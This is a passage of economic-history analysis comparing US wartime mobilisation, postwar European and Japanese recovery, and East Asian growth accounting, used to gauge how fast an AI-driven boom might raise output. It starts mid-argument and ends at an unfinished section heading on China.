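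The estimates agree more closely over a longer period. In 1949, when defence took up only about 5% of the labour force, output was 48 to 53% above its 1939 level in the three lower series and 72% above it in today's official series. Output therefore grew by an average of 4 to 5.6% a year over the decade, two to three times the recent American rate.

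## Idle capacity, new factories or new technology in the American war effort

Americans raised output during the war by putting the unemployed back to work, bringing in people who hadn't been looking for jobs, lengthening the working week, running machines for more hours a day, building new factories and learning to make things with less labour. They also switched from making cars to making tanks, which changed what the economy produced more than how much. The war's lessons for forecasters depend on how much each source contributed.

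### How much slack there was

Idle capacity in a depression is hard to measure because nobody observes what the economy could have produced. Gordon and Krenn (2014), in *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, drew a line of steady growth through actual output in five separate years between 1913 and 1954 and used it as their estimate of potential output. A more common method, which smooths actual output, would imply that America's potential output fell by 25% between 1927 and 1932, although the working-age population kept growing. Gordon and Krenn's gaps between actual and potential output also closely follow the share of people in work, unlike the gaps from the smoothing method.

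By this measure, output was 22% below potential in early 1939, 3% below it in the third quarter of 1941, and back at potential a few weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor that December. Closing a gap that large raises output by about a quarter. Official output rose 78% between 1939 and 1943, so without that effect the rise is 43%, or 9.4% a year. Kuznets preferred an estimate that put the total rise at only 49%, which leaves 19%, or 4.5% a year, about as fast as West Germany grew between 1960 and 1973.

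These calculations slightly overstate the contribution of slack, because output was already recovering during 1939 and the average gap for the year was smaller. Gordon and Krenn also point out that potential output may have grown slowly in the 1930s, when firms invested very little. In that case there was less slack to begin with, and it ran out earlier in 1941.

The economy had far more spare workers than spare factories. Official unemployment was 14.6% in 1940 and 9.9% in 1941. Counting people in government relief jobs as employed, the 1941 rate was 6.0%. But steel mills went from using only 40% of their capacity in 1938 to 97% in 1941, about as much as in any later year of the war. By January 1941 machine-tool factories were running 24 hours a day, seven days a week. One company in a Vermont town of 5,000 people, which made a twentieth of the country's machine tools, was quoting delivery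 times of up to a year. Prices across the economy rose 9.3% in the year to the end of 1941.

The change from slack to shortage also affected private spending. Government purchases doubled from 13% to 26% of GDP between the spring of 1940 and the end of 1941. Gordon and Krenn's central estimate is that each extra dollar of these purchases raised output by $2.50 up to the middle of 1941. This implies that private spending rose too, as newly hired workers spent their wages. The estimate drops sharply when the second half of 1941 is included, because the economy was hitting one shortage after another. From then on, producing more weapons increasingly meant producing less of other things.

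Unemployment fell from 10.9% when Germany invaded France in May 1940 to 1.5% when Japan surrendered in August 1945 (Rockoff, 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). With a labour force of constant size, this would have raised employment by about 10.5% and, with a labour share of 0.7, output by roughly 7%. The quarter that came from closing the whole gap was much larger because firms in a recovery also restart idle machines and give their existing staff more to do.

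### More people, longer weeks and extra shifts

The unemployed could not have filled all the new jobs. They numbered 7.7 million before mobilisation and 3.4 million by Pearl Harbor, according to the Cato Institute. Field (2025) notes in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that the armed forces alone grew from 330,000 people in 1939 to more than 12 million in 1945. A larger share of those left at home had civilian jobs too, so millions of workers came from outside the labour force. Women's labour force participation rose by half during the war, but most of that increase disappeared soon afterwards.

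People with jobs also worked longer hours. According to Higgs's figures, the average week in manufacturing rose by nearly 19% between 1940 and 1944. If every worker's week had lengthened that much, which is surely too generous an assumption, the extra hours would have added about 13% to output.

Firms could also get more out of their existing plants by adding shifts. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, measured this using monthly reports that aircraft manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces. He calculated how many hours people would work at each plant if the Monday morning shift, the busiest of the week, were matched around the clock all week. The plant's rate of use was its actual hours as a percentage of this maximum. The usual peacetime rate was about 35%, or 60 hours a week. The median plant reached 52%, or about 87 hours, at the end of 1942.

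Raising plant use from 60 to 87 hours gets almost 50% more use from the same buildings and machines. By growth accounting, with a capital share of 0.3, this adds about 13% to output, on top of what the extra workers contribute. But this increase came in the industry whose output the government wanted most, and plant use then fell throughout 1943. Aircraft production still surged that year because new floor space was opening and each plane took fewer hours to build. The average production worker's week also fell, from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45.

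Even at the peak, the median aircraft plant was empty or half-staffed for much of the week. Night shifts are unpopular, and managers already had trouble with absenteeism and workers quitting.

### Cars, refrigerators and houses that nobody built

Much of the steel and labour for the weapons came from civilian industries. According to Field, car makers used 18% of the country's steel, 80% of its rubber and 34% of its lead in 1939. In May 1941 the government announced a 20% cut in car production, and that autumn it ordered a 50% cut. The industry's leaders resisted, wrongly arguing that they could convert only a small part of their plant to military work. Christopher Tassava writes that executives in many industries feared losing customers to competitors who kept making civilian goods.

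After car production stopped in February 1942, manufacturers sent half-finished cars and many of their specialised tools to be melted down. Builders started work on 114,600 private homes in 1944, down from 533,200 in 1941. With so little to buy, households saved about a quarter of their income from 1942 to 1944.

The share of manufacturing devoted to transport equipment other than cars, mostly ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2% in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% in 1948. Total government purchases rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, then fell to 16% by 1948, according to Ilzetzki.

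Moving resources from civilian to military production adds little to total output. If a worker who used to build $1,000 worth of cars a month now builds $1,000 worth of tanks, tank production rises and GDP stays the same.

Switching a factory to a new product can reduce output for a while. Rockoff notes that Ford made about 1.55 million cars in 1926 but only 400,000 in 1927, when it had to retool its production line to replace the Model T with the Model A. By February 1929 it had sold a million of the new cars. In 1942 much of American industry went through a similar changeover at about the same time.

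### Factories paid for by the government

Private firms were reluctant to build plants for a war that might end in two years, so the government paid for many plants and let companies run them. The largest builder was the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that spent over $9 billion on 2,300 projects between August 1940 and 1945, according to *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*, PBS's profile of Jesse Jones, who helped run it. The Army spent about another $8 billion on industrial plant.

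Some of these factories went up quickly. Chrysler designed and built a tank plant in seven months and started mass production there in March 1941. In Richmond, California, the industrialist Henry Kaiser's company began building shipyards on mud flats at the end of December 1940 and laid the first keel less than four months later. Aluminium capacity rose sevenfold between 1939 and 1943. American firms had made about 7,000 machine tools a year in the Depression. They made 110,000 in 1940 and 185,000 in 1941, and in August 1942 they were making them at a rate of 365,000 a year.

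Field calculated that government-owned plant added 8% to the capital that manufacturers owned themselves in 1941, 27% in 1942, 41% in 1943 and 50% in 1944. It still added 32% in 1948. So new plant was a large source of wartime growth, certainly in manufacturing, where the capital stock grew much faster than it had in the 1930s.

How useful this plant was after the war is disputed. Field thinks most of it was worth a fraction of its cost. American mass production relied on single-purpose machine tools, and firms scrapped most of these when they stopped making the tank or bomber the tools were built for. Planners had scattered factories around the country to protect them from bombing, which made them awkward to run. When the government sold a plant, there was often only one bidder. By mid-1946 the government held $14.4 billion of surplus goods and equipment.

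Mason objects in *Guns and Ice Cream* that firms quickly turned much of the wartime investment to civilian uses. Some of Field's own examples support this. The aluminium plants supplied postwar aircraft makers and ended one company's dominance of the industry, and pipelines from Texas kept carrying oil to the East Coast. Field describes the Geneva steel mill in Utah as a white elephant, yet it operated until 2002. Plants that made general-purpose materials seem to have kept their value much better than plants that made finished weapons.

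### Gordon and Field on whether the gains lasted

Robert Gordon, who wrote the study of 1939 to 1941 with Krenn, has made the strongest recent case that the war permanently raised American productivity. In a 2016 book on the history of American growth, he called it an "economic miracle" and said it was largely responsible for the rapid growth of the 25 years after 1948. He argued that the pressure of war orders led manufacturers to find better ways of working, which they kept using in peacetime because "people do not forget". He estimated that TFP grew by about 3.4% a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8% in the 1930s.

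Field thinks nearly the opposite, that most of the progress came before Pearl Harbor. He tests this in manufacturing, where wartime learning should have been greatest. He compares 1929, 1941 and 1948, when most production was civilian, to avoid having to price military goods such as tanks. The last column adds government-owned plant, which he counted in later work.

| Growth in US manufacturing, % a year | 1929–41 | 1941–48 | 1941–48, with government-owned plant |
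|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Capital | 1.11 | 3.90 | 6.75 |
| Hours of work | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Contribution of capital (0.3 × growth) | 0.33 | 1.17 | 2.02 |
| Contribution of labour (0.7 × growth) | 0.85 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| TFP | 3.25 | −0.55 | −1.40 |

Between 1941 and 1948, output grew by 1.98% a year, while the growth of capital and labour should have raised it by 2.53%. TFP therefore fell by 0.55% a year, after growing by 3.25% a year from 1929 to 1941. Field treats the steeper fall in the last column as the better estimate. Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds even faster declines during the war, of 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, but those rates depend on the doubtful wartime prices.

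One objection is that the table counts plant that had little use in peacetime. If a factory built for bombers was poorly suited to making washing machines in 1948, growth accounting still treats it as a full unit of capital and records its low output as lower TFP. The TFP figure would then reflect wasted investment as well as any loss of know-how. But output per hour of work in American factories doesn't depend on how capital is measured, and it grew by only 0.04% a year from 1941 to 1948, despite a great deal of new equipment.

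#### Why the end years matter

Restarting idle machines raises measured TFP, so estimating the underlying trend requires comparing years when the economy was about equally busy. Gordon's decades run from one census year to the next, so the 1940s begin in 1940, when nearly 15% of workers were unemployed. Output grew 17.7% in 1941, and including that year adds about 1.6 percentage points to a decade's average growth rate. Gordon counts this rebound in the 1940s, while Field counts it at the end of the Depression.

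Output in the whole economy grew 5.6% a year between 1940 and 1950 but 4.3% between 1941 and 1948. Capital and labour together grew about 1.67% a year over the shorter period, which leaves at most 2.63% for TFP growth, compared with Gordon's 3.4%. For 1929 to 1941, Field puts TFP growth at 2.80% a year instead of 1.8%. When both periods start and end in busy years, TFP growth in the 1940s looks similar to that in the 1930s rather than much faster.

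The gains that did occur in the 1940s came mostly from shops and warehouses, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which had to manage with little new equipment while the war industries got nearly everything. Some wartime inventions addressed shortages that soon ended. For example, builders who couldn't get structural steel supported factory roofs with specially shaped beams of kiln-dried wood.

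A weakness of Field's starting year is that steel mills and machine-tool makers were working at full capacity by late 1941. Manufacturing therefore probably got more from each machine than it would in an ordinary year, which makes 1948 look worse by comparison. Field argues that barely 5% of the defence spending of 1940 to 1945 had happened by Pearl Harbor, and that correcting for the remaining slack in 1941 would make the later decline steeper. That may be true of the whole economy, but for manufacturing the correction could easily make the decline smaller.

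Manufacturing TFP fell by 0.55% a year from 1941 to 1948, or about 4% in total. If the rush of 1941 inflated measured TFP that year by as much, there was no decline. But TFP in 1948 would have had to be about 30% higher for growth since 1941 to match that of 1929 to 1941, and no plausible correction is that large. So the evidence that the war made manufacturing less efficient is weak, while the evidence that it did not speed up progress there is fairly strong. Manufacturing TFP rose again after 1948, by about 1.5% a year until 1973, less than half its growth rate in the 1930s.

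Rockoff, who finds Field persuasive on the whole, suggests a benefit that such figures could leave out. Success in the war may have made engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for research. He tested the idea on the patent record of his father, the chief chemist of a small rubber company, who advised the government on synthetic rubber. His father's successful patent applications fell from 0.8 a year before the war to 0.5 during it, then rose to 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to use anything he had learned in the war, and Rockoff attributes most of the increase to the company's growth. He does remember that his father was proud of his war work.

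### Learning to build ships and planes

The best evidence for Gordon's side comes from individual products. Eighteen American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels based on an old British design. The first from Richmond took eight months, and in November 1942 workers there built and launched one in five days. Economists have since cited the Liberty ships as a textbook case of learning by doing, in which workers need fewer hours per unit as they make more units.

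Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found data in the National Archives on investment and ship quality that earlier researchers had lacked. The yards had added equipment as they built, and accounting for this changed the estimates of learning. In Ilzetzki's reading, the extra equipment explains a large part of the gain in productivity. The yards also saved some labour by building worse ships. Much of the speed came from welding the hulls instead of riveting them, and more than 100 Liberty ships sank within ten years because bad welds had let the hull or deck crack.

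Another problem with studies of learning by doing is that the government gave more orders to factories it expected to deliver, so a link between experience and productivity may only show that productive factories got more work. In the aircraft industry, Ilzetzki found that production lines with high output per hour early in 1944 had built the most planes by the end of the war in Europe, as one would expect if more productive lines received more orders.

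To get around this, he looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. He divided aircraft into six types, such as bombers, fighters and transport planes, and predicted each production line's orders from the number of planes of the same type that all the other plants made that month. If every other bomber plant gets busier, it is probably because the generals want more bombers. Demand for fighters, for instance, rose in 1943, when it became clear that bombers needed an escort. That August, 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on Schweinfurt, which was beyond the fighters' range.

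The data covered 61 plants and 204 combinations of plant and aircraft model. Manufacturers reported how many hours of work went into the last plane they delivered each month and how much floor space they were using. Ilzetzki compared each production line with itself over time and with other lines in the same month.

A production line that got 1% more orders produced about a third of a per cent more planes per hour of work within a year. Total factor productivity rose by about as much, even after allowing for new equipment and longer shifts. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise its productivity by about 26%.

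The gains were largest in the plants with the least room to expand. Where plant use was above the median at the start of the war, the gain in output per hour was 60% larger than elsewhere, and the gain in TFP was twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A factory already running at capacity has to find a better way of working to meet a big order, whereas one with idle capacity can add a shift.

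These plants did so mainly by giving up craft methods. Before the war, workers had built planes almost by hand, to each customer's specifications. Car makers had used production lines for decades, but aircraft managers insisted that a plane had too many parts for that. When the orders came, they adopted standard parts and production lines. The busiest plants also subcontracted about a tenth of their hours within six months of a rise in orders, and they limited absenteeism better than other plants did.

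Ilzetzki's results seem to contradict Field's because the two measure different things. Ilzetzki compares plants that were making the same model as before, so his method leaves out the cost of switching to a new one. Field illustrates how much this can matter with an economy that makes only heavy bombers. The cost of the B-24 falls every month until the factory stops, replaces its tools and starts on the larger B-29, which is far more expensive at first but also gets cheaper every month. An observer would see costs falling at nearly any time, yet the factory may be no more productive at the end than at the start, depending on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24.

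When peace came, firms lost even the skills their workers had built up on the old models, because nobody has since needed to build thousands of identical bombers quickly. American factories made more than 5,000 each of 21 types of aircraft during the war, and had stopped making most of them by the end of 1945. Only one American airliner, the Boeing 737, has since passed 5,000, and it took half a century to reach 10,000.

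### What an AI boom could draw on

The United States has little of the slack it had in 1939. Unemployment averaged a little over 4% in 2025. Reducing it to the 1.5% of August 1945 would give a one-off increase in output of about 2%, compared with 7% for the same calculation in the 1940s. Most women already have paid jobs, so there are also fewer people outside the labour force to recruit. AI could create new slack by putting people out of work faster than they find other jobs, but rehiring them would only restore output they used to produce.

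Factories have more room to raise output. In 2025 American industry used a little over three-quarters of its capacity, by the Federal Reserve's measure, which assumes realistic working schedules. Factories run by machines that could do people's work would not need to keep to those schedules. If today's factories run 60 hours a week, as aircraft plants did in peacetime, robots that kept them running for 90% of all hours could raise their output to about two and a half times its current level. Manufacturing is roughly a tenth of the American economy, so this would add about 15% to GDP, or 3% a year if it took five years.

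Even this is an upper estimate, since refineries and many steel mills already run day and night, and material suppliers would have to keep up. It is still the clearest case where AI could do more than the war did, because tired and absent workers kept the median aircraft plant at 52%. Binder's higher growth estimate depends on the same idea, since it assumes that plants run as in a national emergency. The gain comes only once, and growth then depends on building more plants.

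How far resources can be diverted from other uses depends on how much people are willing to give up. AI investment is still small by the standard of the war. If American companies spent 3% of the country's output on AI in 2026, a generous figure, that would be about $900 billion. Government purchases rose by 35 percentage points of GDP during the war, which would be more than $10 trillion a year today. Companies also cannot ration steel or forbid the sale of cars, as the wartime government did. AI investment adds to GDP growth only to the extent that it rises each year. A rise from 1% to 3% of output over two years would add at most a percentage point a year to spending, and less to GDP if the chips were imported.

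Most war spending went on weapons and soldiers' pay, which added nothing to the country's capacity to produce. Government spending on factories is a better comparison for data centres. The Defense Plant Corporation's $9 billion and the Army's $8 billion together equalled 17% of 1940 GDP. Over five years that is about 3.4% a year, and less as a share of each year's GDP, because the economy was growing. So an AI boom at 3% of output would be about as large, relative to the economy, as the programme that expanded manufacturing capital by half in a few years. A boom of that size could change one sector very quickly, as the war did. To change the whole economy, it would have to last much longer, or the machines would have to start building more of themselves.

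Rockoff finds Field's work encouraging for large projects. He reasons that if mobilisation wasn't a miracle, a country could do something similar again with hard work and a lot of money. He has in mind a switch to renewable energy, which the government would fund, as it did in the war.

The wartime evidence on learning is more favourable to an AI boom than Field's view of the war suggests. Ilzetzki's estimate implies that doubling production cuts the labour and plant needed for each unit by about 20%. Todd assumed the same rate for the cost of robots, although his rule is about production over time and Ilzetzki measured the effect of current orders. The largest gains came in factories already at full capacity, so a shortage of robot gears might push gear makers to find better methods as well as build more plants. Demand for robots would also presumably continue after the first rush, whereas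 demand for bombers ended with the war.

Frequent redesigns could undo part of this advantage. Tesla was still having trouble with its robot's hands and gears in the autumn of 2026, and a factory that has to start again with each new design is in the same position as the bomber plant Field describes. How much learning carries over from one model to the next will probably matter more than how fast costs fall within each model.

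## Postwar recovery and the East Asian miracles

The American war boom lasted six years and seems to have added little to the efficiency of American factories. West Germany and Japan lost the war, then grew fast for more than two decades. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore later grew about as fast for at least as long. Economists attribute these longer spurts largely to rebuilding what war had destroyed, moving workers out of farming, and adopting methods that richer countries already used. A rich, undamaged country can't do these things, or can't do them on the same scale.

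### How much growth rebuilding can give

Suppose a war destroys half of a country's capital but none of its workforce, and that the capital share is one third. Output falls only to 0.5^(1/3), or 79% of its old level, because each remaining machine now has more workers available to run it. Replacing the lost capital raises output by 26%, back to its old level. That is growth of 2.3% a year over ten years, or 1.2% a year over twenty.

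Between 1950 and 1973, output rose 3.8-fold in West Germany and more than sevenfold in Japan. Rebuilding alone could have produced the German rise only if the war had destroyed about 98% of the country's capital.

West Germany lost very little productive capacity in the war (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008, *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*). Despite the bombing, industrial capacity in mid-1944 was more than a third above its 1936 level, and in 1948 it was still 13% above. The total capital stock was slightly below its prewar level in 1950, mainly because bombs had destroyed so much city housing. The workforce had grown because millions of refugees had arrived from the east.

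Production nevertheless fell by about two thirds between mid-1944 and mid-1945. Allied bombers had begun to focus on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways, so coal could not get from the mines to the factories. In 1947 West German mines still produced only about half as much coal as in 1938. According to a column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about research, the loss of housing also stranded workers in the countryside, far from the factories. The division of Germany cut firms off from their suppliers.

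The early recovery came mostly from getting existing plants running again, as in America after the Depression, and growth accounts record it as total factor productivity (TFP). West German TFP grew by about 18% a year from 1946 to 1950, by Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures. Those figures also imply that output regained its 1938 level around 1950, just as the decade of 8% growth began. The population had grown by 18%, so output per person was still about 15% lower than in 1938. Output per person grew by 7% a year in the 1950s, a rate that would have closed the gap in two or three years.

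### The reconstruction thesis

Some economists think recovery lasted much longer than this. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued in the 1960s that an economy recovers until it reaches the level it would have reached without the war, and that this level keeps rising with the skills of the workforce. Suppose West German output per person would otherwise have grown 2% a year from 1938. By 1950 it would have been 27% above its 1938 level, but it was actually 15% below. An economy growing 7% a year from there would catch up with the 2% path in eight or nine years, around 1959. West German growth roughly halved at about that time.

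Eichengreen and Ritschl find that West German output per worker grew by 6.9% a year in the 1950s, mostly because total factor productivity grew by 5.4% a year. They attribute this chiefly to recovery from the collapse of 1944 to 1946. If a shortage of capital had been holding the economy back, capital per worker should have grown about three times as fast as output per worker, given a capital share of one third. Instead it grew more slowly, by 4.6% a year.

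In *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth* (2018), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts reads their results as implying that recovery contributed up to 3.5 of those 5.4 points. Without the 3.5 points, West Germany would have grown about 4.5% a year in the 1950s, close to its rate in the 1960s.

In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008), Vonyó concluded that reconstruction explains most of the growth of the leading Western economies in both the 1950s and the 1960s, and that growth slowed once reconstruction was complete. In *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* (2014), he found that West German industry expanded between 1938 and 1955 entirely by adding labour and capital. By 1955 productivity was still no higher than before the war, which left a backlog of improvements that kept growth high for years.

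But recovery from the war can't explain how far West Germany eventually got. Its output per hour was 76% of Britain's in 1938, 62% in 1950, 96% in 1960 and 109% in 1973. Part of the rise above 76% may have been delayed recovery from the First World War and the slump of the 1930s. Eichengreen and Ritschl extend Germany's 1900–1913 growth trend and find that the postwar economy returned to it. But Crafts and Mills, in *Europe's Golden Age*, find that nearly every Western European country ended up richer than its pre-1914 trend predicted. A trend projected across half a century depends heavily on the years chosen to draw it, so neither result is decisive.

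Wendy Carlin's *West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* suggests that investment and catching up with richer countries account well for West German growth from 1960 to 1973 but can't fully account for growth in the 1950s. A reasonable interpretation is that postwar recovery added to a slower catch-up that continued after the recovery ended.

The thesis fits Japan less well. Even if Japan had lost half its capital, replacing it would have raised output by only about a quarter. Recovery from the disruption of defeat could have added more, but Japan's output grew 9.4% a year from 1960 to 1973, faster than West Germany's grew even in the 1950s. Recovery alone can't explain growth that fast as late as 28 years after the war.

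### Leaving the farm

In a poor country, many people work on farms that would produce almost as much without them. Suppose 40 of every 100 workers are farmers who each produce 1 unit a year, and the other 60 work in industry and produce 3 each. Total output is 220. If 20 farmers move to factories and produce as much as the workers already there, output rises to 260. That is an 18% gain, or 1.7% a year over ten years, with no improvement in how anyone farms or manufactures. The factories need to invest in more machines for the new workers, and the gain stops once few farmers are left to move.

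Estimates for real economies are smaller. In West Germany the share of workers outside farming rose from 77.8% in 1950 to 86.7% in 1960. Eichengreen and Ritschl assumed that farms lost no output when workers left, which exaggerates the gain, and still got at most 0.73 percentage points of growth a year. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) cites Bart van Ark's estimates of the gains from shifts among ten sectors, which were 0.9 points in West Germany, 1.2 in Spain and 1.4 in Italy.

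Estimates of how much workers leaving farming added to growth depend heavily on the method, though. The usual calculations treat rising farm output per worker as a gain made within farming, but it often rises because surplus workers have left. For Spain between 1950 and 1974, correcting for this raises the contribution of the shift from 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points a year. The true figure probably lies between the two, since some farmers would have adopted tractors and fertiliser anyway.

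The economist Peter Temin thought the move out of farming explained Western Europe's growth better than the war did. Comparing 15 countries, he found that those with the most farm workers in 1950 grew fastest, while the size of the wartime loss made little difference. Eichengreen and Ritschl reran the comparison and found that both mattered. When they measured the loss from 1941 to 1946 instead of from 1938 to 1948, the war mattered more. They had good reasons for changing the dates, but with only 15 countries, a result that depends on that choice is not very secure.

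China had a far larger farm workforce to draw on, which is one reason its spurt could last so long.

### Foreign methods and the institutions to use them

Firms in a poorer country can copy machines and ways of working that took firms elsewhere decades to develop, but they may not use them efficiently. Crafts and Woltjer reproduce estimates by the economist Michal Jerzmanowski, who split each country's 1960 TFP shortfall against the United States into a part due to technology and a part due to using technology inefficiently. France's TFP was 72% of the American level, and the whole gap came from inefficiency. Italy's was 67%, with a technology gap of only 6%. Western Europe closed much of the efficiency gap by 1985.

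Closing France's entire 1960 gap would have raised its output by about 40%. Forethought guessed that output would rise far more, by a factor of ten, if AI brought ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best.

The table gives Crafts and Woltjer's growth accounts in percentage points a year. The capital and education columns include the weights from the growth accounting formula, so the last three columns add up to the growth of output per hour.

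| Economy and period | Output per hour | Capital per hour | Education | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–74 | 2.71 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| West Germany, 1950–74 | 5.61 | 1.68 | 0.64 | 3.29 |
| Italy, 1950–74 | 6.71 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 3.93 |
| Japan, 1950–74 | 7.10 | 2.49 | 0.51 | 4.10 |
| Taiwan, 1960–90 | 6.14 | 3.08 | 0.59 | 2.47 |
| South Korea, 1960–90 | 4.88 | 2.78 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
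| Singapore, 1960–90 | 4.96 | 3.34 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

TFP accounts for nearly 60% of growth in West Germany, Italy and Japan, but for only about a quarter in South Korea and Singapore. In Europe and Japan, TFP includes the gains from adopting foreign methods, moving workers out of farming and recovering from the war. It may still understate the contribution of foreign methods, because an imported machine is counted as capital, including the technology built into it.

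Economists disagree about why some countries copied much better than others. Mancur Olson argued that defeat broke up the cartels and lobbies that protect inefficient firms. Eichengreen and Ritschl found little sign of this in West Germany. Many of the same people ran big business before and after 1945, and the competition law of 1957 exempted industries that the government had regulated since the 1930s. Britain also had many cartels but grew much more slowly.

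Eichengreen had earlier proposed a different account, in which unions accepted modest pay rises as long as firms invested the profits. It doesn't fit the first years well, since West German miners won rises of 9 to 10% in 1950 and wage restraint began to have an effect only in the mid-1950s. It may better explain why growth continued.

The evidence that openness to trade helped is better. The VoxEU column argues that the Marshall Plan, America's postwar aid programme, helped mainly through its conditions, which required governments to free trade and lift wartime controls. Spain, which was left out of the plan, opened to trade in 1959, and Crafts cites an estimate that this added a percentage point to its yearly growth for the next decade and a half.

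Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland were about as rich as southern Europe in 1950 but, according to Crafts and Woltjer, grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly under communism. The VoxEU column attributes more of the slower growth to war deaths and expulsions, which left Eastern Europe short of workers, and to low investment.

### Young's accounts for four economies

Until the 1990s many economists assumed that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had also grown fast mainly by becoming more productive. Young (1994) tested this in *The Tyranny of Numbers* by rebuilding the growth accounts from censuses, wage surveys and investment records. He counted different kinds of workers and capital separately, and weighted workers by their pay, so that an experienced engineer counted for more than a school leaver.

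The table gives his results in percentage points a year. The contributions of capital and labour are calculated from his growth rates and income shares. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.

| Economy and period | Output growth | From capital | From labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
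| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Added labour and capital account for about two thirds of growth in Hong Kong, around four fifths in Taiwan and South Korea, and all of it in Singapore. TFP growth was respectable everywhere except Singapore, but it was not unusual. Young listed similar studies that found TFP growth of 2.0% a year in Brazil between 1950 and 1980 and 3.4% in Italy between 1952 and 1973.

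Singapore's extra inputs came from more people working, more schooling and more investment. The share of its people in work rose from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990, as birth rates fell and many more women took jobs. This accounted for 2.6 of the 6.6 percentage points of annual growth in output per person. The share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. Investment rose from 11% of output in 1960 to 47% in 1984. South Korea's investment rose from about 5% of output in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. Investment in Hong Kong stayed roughly level, which helps explain why Hong Kong got less of its growth from capital.

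Singapore's data have serious gaps. The official index did not correct for price changes in at least 40% of manufacturing output, and Young had to estimate construction in the 1950s from cement imports. He thought these problems did not threaten his conclusion, and where he had doubts he often chose the figure that favoured Singapore. In the published version, *The tyranny of numbers* (1995), he raised his estimate of Singapore's TFP growth slightly, to 0.2% a year.

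### Hsieh's reply from wages and profits

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, measured TFP from what labour and capital earned instead of how much of them each country used. All national income goes to workers or to owners of capital, so *Y* = *wL* + *rK*, where *w* is the real wage and *r* is the return on a unit of capital. Turning this into growth rates and subtracting the growth of *L* and *K* leaves

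TFP growth = labour share × growth of *w* + capital share × growth of *r*

If an hour of work and a machine both earn more than before, the economy must be getting more out of them. In principle this calculation and Young's give the same answer, so any difference means some of the data are inconsistent.

Young's and Hsieh's estimates of TFP growth agreed for Hong Kong and South Korea, but Hsieh's was 1 point a year higher for Taiwan and more than 2 points higher for Singapore. In Young's figures, Singapore's capital grew 11.5% a year and its output 8.5%, so output per unit of capital fell about 3% a year. If capital's share of income stayed the same, the return on capital should have halved over the 24 years, but Hsieh found that it stayed constant. With Young's capital share of 0.53, assuming a constant return instead of a 3% yearly fall adds 1.6 points to Singapore's TFP growth, which accounts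 for most of the gap between the two estimates.

Young's and Hsieh's estimates of Singapore's productivity growth could be reconciled if the national accounts overstated investment. The country would then have had less capital than Young thought and used it more productively. Crafts and Woltjer cite Hsieh's estimate of 1.6% a year, which makes Singapore's productivity growth ordinary instead of dismal.

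Other economists have suggested that Young's method understates TFP growth in all these countries. If it is hard to replace workers with machines, and new technology mainly saves labour, the standard formula attributes too much growth to capital. Crafts and Woltjer cite calculations suggesting that a correction could add about 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Even then, TFP would have grown more slowly there than in southern Europe during its own catch-up. Hsieh's reply makes Singapore's productivity record look much better, but the general finding holds, because South Korea, the fastest grower of the four, still got most of its growth from added inputs.

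Added inputs and better methods also depend on each other. If Korean firms had kept buying machines without learning to use better ones, returns would have fallen and investment would have slowed. So the growth accounts don't show that Korea could have grown nearly as fast without foreign technology.

### What inputs can do when labour is limited

Young described the gains from more work, schooling and investment as "one-shot increases in output". Singapore can't double the share of its people in work again or quadruple its investment rate of 47%, because either would take the figure past 100%. By his figures, Singapore's growth in output per unit of labour, adjusted for education and experience, had already slowed from 9.2% a year in the late 1960s to 2.7% in the 1970s and 0.2% in the 1980s. South Korea had not yet slowed by 1990, and its TFP growth had picked up to about 2.5% a year.

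Economists who expect modest growth from AI can read the growth accounts as evidence that it is hard to grow quickly through better technology alone. Japan's TFP grew 4.1% a year over 24 years, when it could copy better methods from abroad. The United States would have to invent its improvements, so reaching even Japan's rate would be extraordinary.

The same figures are more encouraging to someone who expects machines to supply the labour. On Young's estimates, Singapore grew 8.5% a year for 24 years with almost no gain in TFP. Its growth was held back because labour grew only half as fast as capital. If labour had grown as fast as capital, with TFP growth unchanged, output would have grown about 11% a year in Singapore and 15% in South Korea. Growth would have been somewhat faster still if some of the extra output had been invested. Growth in Binder's model of an automated economy starts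 at about the Korean rate.

But these countries started with very little capital, so heavy investment expanded it quickly. If a rich country's capital is worth three years of output and loses 5% of its value a year to wear, investing 40% of output, as Singapore did, would increase that capital by only about 8% a year. For capital to grow 30% a year at that investment rate, it would have to be worth little more than one year's output. East Asian saving rates would therefore not be enough unless machines became much cheaper relative to what they produce, so estimates like Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 for a machine that does one person's work matter a great deal.

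## China's catch-up and how long fast growth lasts

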